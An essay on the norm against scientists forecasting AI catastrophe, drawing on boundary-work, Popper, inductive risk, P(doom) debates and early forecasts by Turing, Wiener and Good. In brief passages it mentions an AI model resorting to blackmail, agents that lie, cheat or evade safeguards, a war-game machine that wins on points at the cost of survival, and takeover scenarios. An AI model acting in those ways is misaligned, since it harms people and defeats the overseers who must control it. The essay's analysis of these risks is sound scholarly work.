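# The norm against scientists forecasting and its effect on who speaks about AI risk

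## What the norm against forecasting is and how it could affect who speaks

The norm against forecasting is the expectation that scientists, speaking as scientists, do not make long-range predictions that nobody can yet test. In July 2025, the podcaster Lex Fridman asked Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist by training who runs the AI company Google DeepMind, for the probability that human civilisation destroys itself. In keeping with the norm, Hassabis declined to give a number because it "would imply a level of precision that is not there" (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*). He still called the risk "definitely non-zero" and thought research on it probably needed ten times the present effort.

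Hassabis is reticent about the probability of disaster, but he does make other forecasts. In the same conversation, he said he expected AI to have perhaps ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution, ten times faster. He also gave even odds that artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI as capable as a person across most intellectual work, would arrive by 2030, according to Marketing AI Institute's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis Reveals His Vision for the Future of AI*. At an event that Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) co-hosted, he predicted that in ten years people would see the present as "the foothills of the singularity", a term for runaway technological change. *Notes on Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast with Demis Hassabis* reports that he gave a different reason for his reticence about disaster in an earlier interview. He said that Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, two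 pioneers of modern AI, disagree about the danger, so evidently nobody knows.

The norm is unwritten, so anyone describing it has to infer it from what scientists do and how they talk about one another. Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, comes close to stating it in *Science and speculation* (2026). Cotra writes that science has "epistemically conservative norms" about which evidence and arguments are admissible, much as a court excludes rumours about a defendant even when they carry some information. Cotra was describing evidence in general, but it is a short further step to infer that these norms most restrict forecasts of unprecedented events.

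### Tested predictions and long-range forecasts

Scientists routinely make predictions. An astronomer predicts the minute of an eclipse, and an AI researcher may estimate how well a larger model will score on a test before training it. Anyone can compare these predictions with the results. A long-range forecast concerns events years or decades ahead, and no one can check it against data available today.

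The difference is how long readers must wait to learn whether a claim is right, so a claim can move from one class to the other as its date approaches. *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg, 2026) recounts that in November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expected that some time in 2027 an AI would be able to match the staff of an AI laboratory at research. Readers will soon know whether the group was right. The same claim made in 1995 would have been a long-range forecast.

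Forecasts of disaster also combine several claims. In *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, the physicist Edwar Davila Montenegro (2026) examined a warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Davila Montenegro pointed out that a forecaster who predicts dangerous capabilities by 2030 must also argue that someone will deploy them, that they will defeat the safeguards, and that they will then eliminate humanity. Multiplying guessed probabilities for each step can mislead, because the uncertainties may be linked.

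For example, suppose each of the four steps has an even chance on its own. If they are independent, the chance of all four is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 6%. If one underlying fact, such as how fast AI improves, decides all four together, the chance is 50%, eight times higher, even though the guess for each step is the same. Davila Montenegro did not conclude that analysis is impossible. Researchers can study mechanisms and test components, and a credible forecast includes its assumptions and the observations that would change it.

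### The vocabulary of AI forecasting

AI catastrophe means very large and possibly irreversible harm caused by AI, up to human extinction. Claims that this could happen have reached ordinary news. In *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Brown (2026) reported that people in the industry believe AI could exterminate humanity within the decade.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people, but definitions vary. Martin Ford, who interviewed 23 prominent figures in the field, treated it as another name for human-level AI (Ford (2018), in *Architects of Intelligence*). According to *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), people often conflate it with "superintelligence" and "strong AI", and some researchers think present methods can never achieve it while others think language models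 already have. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) argues that the term has no scientifically grounded definition and that its vagueness makes existing bad science worse. A forecast of "AGI by 2030" therefore means little unless the forecaster defines AGI.

A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. Ford asked his interviewees for one in a standard form, the year by which human-level AI had a 50% chance of existing. Only two let him print their names with their answers. The inventor Ray Kurzweil said 2029, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks said 2200.

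P(doom) is short for "probability of doom", a person's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, called it "suddenly mainstream" and gave the example of Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, who put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at over 10%. Wennerberg quotes another safety researcher, Buck Shlegeris, as giving a figure of about 20%. Shlegeris's figure covers a single year and includes enslavement and the collateral damage of a major war as well as death, so it isn't directly comparable to Hubinger's.

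### Boundary-work

The sociologist Thomas Gieryn's concept of boundary-work best explains why scientists might keep a norm against forecasting. In boundary-work, scientists attribute selected characteristics to science so that some rival activity falls outside it. In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science* (1983), Gieryn used three cases to study how scientists draw this line in public and what they gain by it. Philosophers had long searched instead for a property that separates science from everything else, such as Karl Popper's falsifiability, the possibility that data could refute a theory.

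John Tyndall lectured at the Royal Institution in London in the second half of the nineteenth century, when British scientists had few posts and little money. The Church had authority over schools and the explanation of natural events, and engineers got the credit for steam engines and telegraphs. Tyndall presented science as empirical when he argued against the Church. To check a theory, he said, "we have simply to compare the deductions from it with the facts of observation". He encouraged an experiment in which the nation would pray for one hospital and investigators would compare its death rates before and after, but nobody carried it out. When he compared science with engineering, he presented it as theoretical. He said brewers knew from experience which conditions make beer succeed, but not why. He also called science useful when the rival was religion and valuable for its own sake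 when the rival was engineering. Gieryn did not think Tyndall was dishonest, since science has all of these sides and Tyndall chose whichever helped to enlarge its authority.

The second case is the exclusion of George Combe, who practised phrenology, the reading of character from bumps on the skull, in early nineteenth-century Edinburgh. For a time, the public regarded him as a scientist. When the philosopher William Hamilton ran experiments that apparently contradicted one of his claims about the brain, Combe replied that phrenology was an "estimative" science and not an "exact" one, so Hamilton's measurements did not refute it. He also told his audiences to observe nature and judge for themselves, while his opponents held that only trained people could. His opponents prevailed. Combe failed to get the university's chair of logic, and the British Association for the Advancement of Science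 would not let him form a phrenological section. Gieryn saw the anatomists who opposed Combe as protecting their exclusive claim to be called scientists.

Gieryn's last case is about scientists protecting their autonomy. In 1982 the Reagan administration wanted tighter control over unclassified research that might help the Soviet military. A panel of the US National Academy of Sciences replied that universities produce basic knowledge, not instructions for building hardware, and that open scientific communication had played a very small part in the leakage of technology. In the same report, the panel reminded legislators that American technology depends on basic research. It separated science from its uses when it wanted freedom from control, but linked them when it wanted funds. Gieryn argues that scientists make this separation partly to avoid blame for what others do with scientific knowledge.

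Gieryn does not discuss forecasting, so applying his idea to it is an inference. He lists opposing descriptions of science that scientists can choose between, including exact or estimative, and limitless or limited to certain domains. A scientist who refuses to forecast chooses "exact" and "limited". This would protect the field, because failed predictions, including several famous ones from early AI research, would then count only against the people who made them. The autonomy case suggests that researchers could also benefit from separating the study of algorithms from what companies do with them, because they could then treat catastrophe as someone else's subject.

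Some current writing looks much like what Gieryn described in Edinburgh. In *The Doom Franchise* (2026), Ben Recht, a researcher who teaches a graduate seminar on forecasting, described the people around him who warn of AI doom as a "millenarian death cult" that gets "illusory objectivity" from charts and simulations. Academics also police claims about the present. *Stop Making Unscientific AGI Performance Claims* (2024) warned researchers against using words such as "intelligence" and "emergence" loosely, because they carry great responsibility for what the public comes to believe.

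A claim can be boundary-work and still be true. The anatomists were protecting their position when they rejected phrenology, but phrenology was also false. The idea of boundary-work also doesn't place forecasting permanently outside science, since Gieryn (1998), in *Cultural Boundaries of Science*, found no stable criteria that absolutely separate science from non-science.

### How the norm could shape the debate

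The most direct effect would be self-censorship. A researcher who privately takes AI catastrophe seriously may expect colleagues to find the subject strange or hear it as an attack on the field, and so write about something else. The preface to *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) reports no known technical research agenda that explicitly discussed the risk of human extinction from AI at length, and attributes the shortage of technical writing to possible "historical factors". The shortage is well documented but its cause is not, and researchers may have been afraid to write about the subject or may have seen no reason to.

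If researchers keep quiet, the subject may pass to people with no scientific standing to lose. In his introduction, Ford named Elon Musk, Henry Kissinger and Stephen Hawking as the public figures sounding the alarm in 2018, and remarked that none of them was an actual AI expert. To cover the worry fairly, he went to a philosopher, Nick Bostrom. All four were well known, but none had recognised standing in AI research through a degree, publications, a post or a prize. The norm would produce this pattern, but so would newspapers' preference for quoting celebrities.

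Audiences may also discount those who do speak. At a book talk in 2026, Wennerberg asked why activists who fear extinction and protesters against data centres have so little to do with each other, and the audience laughed. He also saw a drawback to caution, since the threat to human life in Shlegeris's post lay "buried within paragraphs of dry qualifiers". Speakers who hedge as scientists should may fail to alarm anyone, but if they don't hedge, they sound like cranks. Some discounting has nothing to do with forecasting. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball objects to the speakers' motives, arguing that the AI industry itself imposed the extinction story.

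The three effects could reinforce one another. When most warnings come from outsiders, audiences associate warnings with outsiders, and a researcher then has more to lose by giving one. This is conjecture, but it would explain how a mild norm could have a large effect.

### Other explanations of silence

Many researchers may have said nothing about catastrophe because they did not believe in it, and others because they thought different harms mattered more. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio gave Ford both reasons in 2018. He said that scenarios of runaway superintelligence were "not compatible with how we build AI right now", and that such fears perhaps drew attention away from killer robots, political manipulation and biased data. He also said that things might be different in a few decades, adding "I have no idea", and that for him this was science fiction. His answer combines disbelief,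 a ranking of harms and a refusal to forecast, so a reader cannot tell which of them explains his position.

Some researchers had not given AI risk much thought. According to the forum post *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk disagreements in ML*, that attitude, or a middling level of worry, was more common in the field than a reasoned view that the risk is tiny. The post cites a mid-2022 survey in which 48% of researchers with recent papers at two leading conferences put the chance of an extremely bad long-term outcome at 10% or more. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy, *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk*, thought people disagreed mainly about how far abstract argument can support strong conclusions without directly relevant data. Researchers who distrust such arguments are not hiding their views about the risk.

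Employers and contracts may also keep people quiet, above all at the frontier AI companies, which build the most capable models. If so, people should speak more openly when they leave. In September 2026 Siegler (2026), in *AI's "No Fate" Future*, complained that hardly a few hours passed without someone at a leading laboratory warning of extinction, and linked to one staff member's exit post. But by late 2026 some people were also speaking out while still employed. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* mentions both a departing employee and a safety researcher at Anthropic who was not leaving. The AI researcher Geoffrey Irving also publicly gave a figure of about 50% for the chance that everyone dies (Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*).

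The explanations lead to different expectations, which evidence can partly check.

| Explanation | Private views | Public wording | When people speak up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-censorship under the norm | More worried than public statements suggest | General concern without dates or numbers | After respected colleagues have done so |
| Disbelief in the risk | Same as public views | Open dismissal, or no mention | After a change of mind |
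| Greater concern about other harms | Some worry, ranked low | Bias, weapons, jobs | Mainly when asked |
| Limits set by employers | More worried than public statements suggest | Guarded in the job, blunt afterwards | On leaving; academics speak throughout |

When Ford asked his 23 interviewees to guess a year, five declined, and of the 18 who answered, all but Kurzweil and Brooks wanted their guess to stay anonymous. Disbelief in catastrophe cannot explain this, because Ford asked about AI's abilities, not its dangers. Reluctance to forecast on the record could explain it, but so could pressure from an employer's press office. The sample is also tiny, and Ford picked it himself.

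A scientist's wording is weaker evidence of the norm's influence than it looks. Hassabis's answer to Fridman avoids a number, as expected under the norm, but a person with no reputation to protect and no idea of the odds would answer the same way. A gap between someone's private and public views is stronger evidence, if one can be found. The norm could still have an effect without such a gap, because a researcher trained to give untested arguments no weight may never become privately worried.

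## The case for keeping the norm and the case for relaxing it

Long before anyone had to decide how to treat warnings about AI, philosophers were arguing about whether scientists should forecast. People who favour caution often draw on Karl Popper, the philosopher of falsifiability, who dated his work on the philosophy of science to the autumn of 1919 (Popper, 1957, in *Science*). His account of science also appealed to scientists. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, the cosmologist Hermann Bondi declared that science was nothing more than its method, and that Popper had said all there was to say about the method.

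### Prediction and prophecy

Popper distinguished conditional predictions from prophecies. A conditional prediction has the form "if you want A, do B", as a Mises Institute article on his politics puts it, and anyone can test it by doing B and seeing whether A follows. A prophecy has the form "A will happen". Popper thought science consists of conditional predictions, and he accused Marx of prophecy because Marx claimed to know the main course of history in advance.

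Astronomers seem to be an exception, since they predict eclipses unconditionally. Popper argued that they can do this because the solar system is isolated, stable and repetitive, while societies are none of these. He also argued that the course of history depends on what people will learn, and that nobody can predict the content of a future discovery because predicting it would mean making the discovery now.

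Both arguments apply to AI, whose development happens only once and depends on ideas that researchers don't yet have. But the argument about discovery rules out only detailed descriptions of future inventions. A forecaster can still extend a steady trend in computer performance without knowing which inventions will continue it. Many warnings about AI are also already conditional. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two long-standing advocates of the view that advanced AI would be fatal, called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Popper approved of predictions in this form, but the direct way to test this one is to build such an AI.

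### Three ways to justify a probability

Two Princeton computer scientists, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), make the most detailed recent case for caution in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They object to governments acting on forecasts of extinction, though not to forecasting it as an academic activity. They argue that the state in a liberal democracy should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so a forecaster whose number supports a restriction must explain that number to the public. They know of only three ways to justify such a forecast.

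The inductive way to estimate a risk is to count similar past cases. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, called the reference class. Choosing the class always takes some judgement, but for car accidents the choice might change the estimate by only 20% or so. Human extinction caused by AI has no close precedent. Forecasters have tried using the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes, but Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these helps predict whether people will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal adds that a trendline of deaths caused by AI so far would probably give a very low chance of extinction, but would reflect present technology rather than the future technology that people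 worry about.

A deductive estimate comes from a trusted model of how the world works. In Narayanan and Kapoor's example, Sherlock Holmes puts his chance of catching a suspect at exactly two-thirds because he has worked out what the man is looking for and where it might be. Astronomers make real estimates of this kind for asteroids. They have seen thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones, and data from nuclear weapons tests help them estimate how large an impact would darken the sky and ruin agriculture. For AI, some forecasters assume that a machine as capable as a person needs about as much computation as a human brain, and then guess how much the brain uses. Even if both guesses were right, they would not show whether people could control the machine.

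That leaves subjective estimates, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". In late 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a months-long tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters, people chosen for their accuracy on short-range questions, tried to persuade one another. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The 75th-percentile estimate among AI experts was 12%, at least a hundred times the 25th-percentile estimate among superforecasters. Participants could see each other's reasons, but few changed their minds.

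Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to argue that a forecaster's record on other questions is little reason to trust such a guess. Forecaster F always reports the true probability of an event. Forecaster G does the same but never goes below 1%, and so overstates a one-in-a-million danger by a factor of ten thousand. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, F and G differ on only one event in a hundred, and by at most one percentage point. Under the Brier score, the squared gap between a stated probability and what happened, G's average is worse than F's by roughly 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one millionth. Luck moves the scores by far more than that, and its effect on an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of forecasts, so it would take about a trillion forecasts to show with 95% confidence that F is better. With the logarithmic score, which penalizes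 confident mistakes more heavily, it would still take about a hundred million.

The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who assigns 0% to something that then happens, so a forecaster who is unsure has a reason to round up. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect other upward biases. People who believe that AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people already worried about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting.

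These arguments establish that nobody can verify a high estimate, but not that the estimate is too high. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that forecasters may also have reasons to underestimate the risk, but they find these less persuasive and leave them out, arguing that people who want to restrict freedom carry the burden of evidence. A reader objected in the essay's comments that uncertainty could mean the risk is higher as well as lower. Narayanan and Kapoor also assert that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, but they have no better basis for that forecast than the people they criticise have for theirs.

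The complaint about evidence has some support in the academic literature. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found that many made bold claims without substantiating them.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor define a "speculative" risk more exactly, as one that may really be zero, where further research could show whether it is. On this definition, calling a risk speculative is a reason to study it. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and more measurements then settled the question. Nuclear war is not speculative in this sense, because no observation made today could settle whether it will happen. Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI causes disaster by pursuing goals its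 makers did not intend, speculative in the same way as the asteroid.

### The charge that doom is unfalsifiable

A harsher criticism is that no evidence could ever count against some predictions of catastrophe. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) made this criticism of Yudkowsky and Soares in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. All three critics have a stake in the matter, since they published the essay on their own AI company's website, and they open it by saying that their opponents expect their work to destroy the world.

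Yudkowsky and Soares hold that AIs trained by methods like today's will end up with preferences very different from human ones, and that once such AIs are more powerful than people, they will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences. Barnett and his co-authors ask what the theory predicts about earlier and weaker systems, without demanding a hostile superintelligence as proof, and call it "functionally unfalsifiable" if it predicts nothing about them. Yudkowsky and Soares cite examples including an Anthropic model that resorted to blackmail and a chatbot that called itself "MechaHitler". The critics answer that these are human vices and so count against alien motives.

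Yudkowsky and Soares say that a friendly chatbot is weak evidence of friendly motives, because its makers trained it to imitate people and please customers. Barnett and his co-authors also object to this reasoning, which they compare to suspecting a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office of plotting to poison everyone. The comparison isn't quite fair, since nobody trained the colleague to appear generous, but it identifies a real problem. Readers can't tell what evidence would count against a theory if bad behaviour supports it and good behaviour doesn't weaken it.

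The critics' two main complaints are hard to reconcile. They say the theory is unfalsifiable, but they also say it would most naturally predict that people would catch AIs plotting to kill everyone, which rarely if ever happens. If the theory makes that prediction, it is falsifiable, and the fault lies with authors who refuse to give it up. The opposite claim, that AI will never kill everyone, is also hard to test, because only extinction could refute it and nobody would be left to record the result.

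Haggstrom (2017) regards falsifiability as a valuable and standard part of scientific thinking, but also coined the word "vulgopopperianism", or vulgar Popperianism. The word would suit an argument that a claim is false because nobody can test it. Such a claim is unscientific by Popper's criterion, but it may still be true.

### How much evidence is enough

The main philosophical argument for relaxing the norm is the argument from inductive risk, which the philosopher Richard Rudner made in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Rudner started from the premise that accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of a scientist's job. No evidence completely verifies a hypothesis, so the scientist has to decide when the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be, and that is an ethical judgement.

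Rudner observed that people want a high degree of confidence before accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison, but are content with less before accepting that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Researchers make the same kind of choice when they set a significance level. Working at the 5% level means accepting a false hypothesis about one time in twenty, and nothing in the data makes 5% the right figure. Rudner also wondered how high a probability of avoiding an uncontrollable chain reaction the Manhattan Project scientists had required before the first atomic explosion, and whether they had consciously considered the question in those terms.

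Heather Douglas revived the argument half a century later. In a passage quoted in *Gatekeeping* (Messinger, Metzler and Price, 2026), she contrasts an emergency room with a criminal court. Doctors who suspect a heart attack accept many false alarms so that they miss as few real ones as possible. A court lets some guilty people go so that it convicts as few innocent ones as possible. Douglas concludes that scientists, like everyone else, should have to think about the consequences of their errors.

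One reply is that scientists should report how probable a hypothesis is and leave others to decide what to do. Rudner anticipated this, and said that a scientist who reports a probability of p has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is p, and so has already judged the evidence for that hypothesis to be good enough. Richard Jeffrey (1956) disagreed, arguing that scientists neither accept nor reject hypotheses. Isaac Levi objected that Rudner's argument confuses deciding what to believe with deciding how to act, and that only the second requires value judgements. Henschen, in *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?*, thinks that Douglas and other defenders of the argument have refuted neither objection.

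Jeffrey's objection does little to support a scientist who refuses to forecast. It keeps values out of science by making it the scientist's job to assign probabilities, which a scientist who follows the norm declines to do for distant events. Levi's objection supports such a scientist better, because it lets them suspend belief about AI catastrophe and leave the decision about precautions to a government, though the government must then decide without the scientist's estimate.

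### Price's low bar for catastrophe

Huw Price, a philosopher of science, applied inductive risk directly to AI. He came to the subject through a concern about scientific reputation. In 2012, while planning the Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk with the astronomer Martin Rees and the programmer Jaan Tallinn, he told Rees that some of the topics seemed "a bit flakey". Rees agreed and said this was why the project mattered. According to Price's *Risk and Scientific Reputation* (2022), the founders hoped Cambridge's name would offset the topics' poor reputation. Price worried about what he calls a reputation trap, in which scientists avoid a disreputable subject for fear of sharing its reputation, so nobody respectable examines the evidence that might improve its standing.

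Price (2023) states in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. The bar for dismissing a risk to the whole species is therefore "exceedingly high". He was criticizing a 2023 *Nature* editorial that told people to stop talking about an AI doomsday because AI already poses risks. Price replied that people can study both kinds of risk, and that *Nature* could not have assembled the expertise to dismiss the warnings with the certainty that such a large risk requires.

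Price compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Engineers had warned that cold weather would damage the rubber seals in the booster rockets, but managers overruled them. NASA's management put the chance of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000 launches, while engineers told the physicist Richard Feynman it was about 1 in 100. Price suggests commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident in 10 million flights as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk when eight billion people are in danger.

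The *Challenger* comparison is also a reply to the complaint that AI risk has no objective probabilities. Nobody had run large trials of shuttle launches in freezing weather either, and risk managers commonly have to use rough expert judgements because doing nothing is also a choice. But Price acknowledges that the comparison is weak in one respect, because the engineers had designed the part that failed, whereas AGI researchers are warning about a machine that does not exist.

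Price's rule sets a bar for taking a risk seriously, which may mean only a research grant or a fair hearing in a journal. Narayanan and Kapoor argue mainly about more burdensome measures, such as laws that restrict who may develop or release powerful models. A person could consistently accept both arguments and conclude that scientists should investigate AI catastrophe while governments hold off on such laws.

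### Cotra's defence of a dangerous caution

Ajeya Cotra's May 2026 essay, which compares science to a court, is unusual because she defends the norm but also fears that it will be fatal. She uses climate change as an example of how the norm delays conclusions. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much human emissions of carbon dioxide would warm the planet. Scientists took about eighty more years to reach a consensus, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change published its first report ninety-four years after his estimate. Cotra writes that someone who weighed all the available evidence rationally would have reached the conclusion much sooner, and that some far-sighted individuals did.

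Waiting for strong evidence delays conclusions, but it lets people agree on facts even though they will never agree on how plausible a strange idea seemed at the start. Scientists also have biases and conflicts of interest, and it is hard to check whether a scientist is honest. It is easier to check whether she registered her hypothesis in advance, whether others could reproduce her result, and whether it passed peer review.

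For this reason, Cotra has more sympathy for Narayanan and Kapoor's essay than most people who share her worries do, though she strongly disagrees with its view of the risk. If governments stopped basing policy on established science, she expects that vaccine bans and other crackpot measures would be more likely to follow than careful AI regulation. Likewise, if judges relaxed the rules of evidence, she thinks the state would probably gain more freedom to punish people it found inconvenient, without justice becoming quicker or more reliable. Cotra grants that the arguments about superintelligence are speculative and that society is right to treat speculation differently from established fact. But she doesn't think "speculative" means "obviously wrong", since Arrhenius was speculating too.

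Cotra thinks that conservative norms have "a serious chance of getting us killed" because AI changes faster than scientists can study it. In a randomised trial by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, AI tools from early 2025 seemed to slow experienced programmers down. When Cotra's colleagues there tried to repeat the trial with tools from late 2025, the design no longer worked. Programmers dropped out or changed which tasks they worked on because they didn't want to risk having to do their normal work without AI.

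Even so, Cotra ends the essay hopeful. Earlier writers feared that superintelligence would arrive without warning, but researchers can now study thousands of public examples of AI agents that lie, cheat or get around safeguards. The evidence won't become as solid as the evidence that tobacco causes cancer, but Cotra thinks it could still produce enough agreement in time to justify serious technical standards, because fast progress in AI also gives scientists more to observe. She doesn't estimate in the essay how likely this is, or how likely human extinction is before 2040. A reader asked for both figures in the comments.

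Much of Cotra's argument depends on her prediction about vaccine bans, which is itself an untested forecast. Her essay also leaves unclear how a scientific standard of proof should apply to policy. A court can properly acquit a defendant for lack of evidence, but a government that waits for proof about AI is choosing to run the risk in the meantime.

### What a threshold requires

Suppose a precaution costs 1 unit and completely prevents a disaster that would cost 1,000. Without the precaution, the expected loss is 1,000 times the probability of the disaster. The precaution is worth taking if that probability is above 0.1%, because the expected loss is then more than 1 unit.

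An adviser who puts the probability at 0.05% expects a loss of 0.5 and should advise against the precaution, while one who puts it at 5% expects a loss of 50 and should advise in favour. Both might call the disaster "unlikely", so a government could not decide from that word alone. The government must still decide even if an adviser declines to give a number. If it then does nothing, it acts as if the probability were below 0.1%, and if it pays for the precaution, it acts as if the probability were above that.

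Narayanan and Kapoor's forecaster G never gives a probability below 1%, so G would recommend this precaution against every disaster of this size, even one with a true probability of one in a million. They calculate that no realistic track record would reveal the mistake. They want governments to avoid going straight from a doubtful number to a costly policy.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that the other quantities are known. If the precaution removes only half of the risk, the threshold doubles to 0.2%. If it makes the disaster more likely, it is not worth taking at any probability. They think laws that keep powerful AI in a few hands could increase the risk by concentrating power and creating single points of failure.

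In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) proposes that experts report their ignorance separately. For example, a die might have a star on one face, nothing on two others, and three faces that nobody has seen. The evidence supports a star on one face in six, which Lohn calls the belief. Up to four faces in six could have a star, which is the plausibility. Someone forced to give a single probability might say one in three, because one of the three visible faces has a star.

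A stated probability of 25% for AI catastrophe could similarly come from very different states of knowledge. One expert might have firm evidence, 25% of it for catastrophe and 75% against. Another might be almost wholly ignorant, with a belief of 0.1% and a plausibility of 99.7%. A government could use Lohn's method to distinguish the two experts, but would still have to decide what to do in the second case, where the belief only just reaches the threshold and the plausibility is far above it.

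The calculation fails when the loss has no limit. If the disaster would do a billion times as much harm as the precaution, the precaution is justified at any probability above one in a billion. Some people count all the human lives that extinction would prevent from ever existing, and for them the loss may be effectively infinite. Any probability above zero would then justify any finite sacrifice. Pascal's wager has the same problem. It is the argument that even a tiny chance of God's existence makes it rational to believe, since the reward is infinite. The rule can also contradict itself, because someone could claim that an advanced AI has a tiny chance of saving humanity from a plague, and by the same arithmetic, people would have to build it.

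Price accepts that the objection is reasonable in general but argues that it doesn't apply to AI, because the probabilities people report are "very far from tiny". He cites a 2021 survey of people who work on long-term risks from AI, who are more likely than others to think the risk is large. His answer therefore depends on the kind of subjective estimate that Narayanan and Kapoor reject. Without such estimates, he would have to specify either a limit on the loss or a probability below which he would ignore the risk.

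### Where the two sides part

Neither side claims to have a reliable probability of extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that by the time concrete evidence exists it may be too late, and Price concedes that a rule about tiny probabilities needs some practical limit. Both accept that the burden of proof can be unequal, but Narayanan and Kapoor put it on anyone who wants to restrict freedom because of a possible catastrophe, while Price puts it on anyone who wants to set the possibility aside.

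People who disagree about the risk itself appear to disagree mostly about what will happen and why. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to analyse what guests on Lex Fridman's podcast said about AI from 2018 to March 2026. They compared thousands of pairs of contradictory conclusions about existential risk and traced each pair to the points it rested on. About 40% of these points were claims about causes, 26% were forecasts, 19% concerned current facts and 11% concerned values. Yann LeCun, who thinks the danger is overstated, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks control is impossible in the long run, both regard extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from a failure.

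Guests who discuss the future of AI on a podcast have already agreed to speculate, so the study can't reveal much about scientists who stay silent. Some people who call the danger speculative also comment on its probability. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) quotes a 2024 newspaper interview in which the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell called the claim that AI could destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative". By calling the claim "very unlikely", she went beyond describing the evidence and made a forecast. The norm is supposed to leave the question open, but it favours one answer if it applies only to people who predict disaster.

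The two sides disagree less about policy than about philosophy. Narayanan and Kapoor support early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and more research on risks, because these would help whether or not superintelligence is possible. Price and Cotra would have little reason to object. A law that slows AI development or limits who can build powerful models is harder to agree on. Its supporters think it would lower the risk of catastrophe, while Narayanan and Kapoor think the law might raise that risk. Price's rule can't settle this by itself, because if catastrophe could follow from either passing the law or rejecting it, the rule requires equally strong grounds for dismissing either danger.

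## Predictions by AI researchers and by outsiders, 1950 to 2022

Alan Turing, the mathematician who laid much of the groundwork for computer science, introduced a test of machine intelligence and forecast how well machines would do on it in the same paper. In the test, which he called the imitation game, an interrogator questions a person and a machine in writing and tries to tell which is which. Turing (1950) expected that in about fifty years a machine would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes.

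He then defended making such forecasts. "No useful purpose is served by concealing these beliefs", he wrote, and he called it a mistake to think that scientists move from one established fact to the next without help from conjecture. He thought conjectures were harmless if the writer kept them apart from proved facts. Turing presumably expected some readers to object, but he attributed the stricter idea of science to the public, not to his colleagues.

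Turing also spoke about danger. Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, quotes his 1951 warning that a thinking machine might leave people "greatly humbled" even if they could switch it off. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, quotes a blunter passage from the same year. In a talk he subtitled "A Heretical Theory", Turing said that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control".

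### Wiener, Good and the 1957 predictions

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), warned in the journal *Science* that machines could cause disaster. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) argued that people may learn too late when to turn off a machine, because machines act faster than people can understand them. Wiener gave the example of a machine that learns to fight a nuclear war by playing war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine might sacrifice national survival to win on points.

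In the same article, Wiener refused to say when a machine would play chess at master level. Friends who worked on the problem expected it in 10 to 25 years, but he wrote that he was no chess expert and did not "venture to make any such predictions". His rule against predicting outside his expertise didn't stop him from discussing catastrophe. He thought scientists had to take "an imaginative forward glance at history" to judge where their work might lead, though he admitted they could do so only to a limited extent.

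In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing as a wartime codebreaker, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He judged it "more probable than not" that people would build such a machine within the twentieth century (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*).

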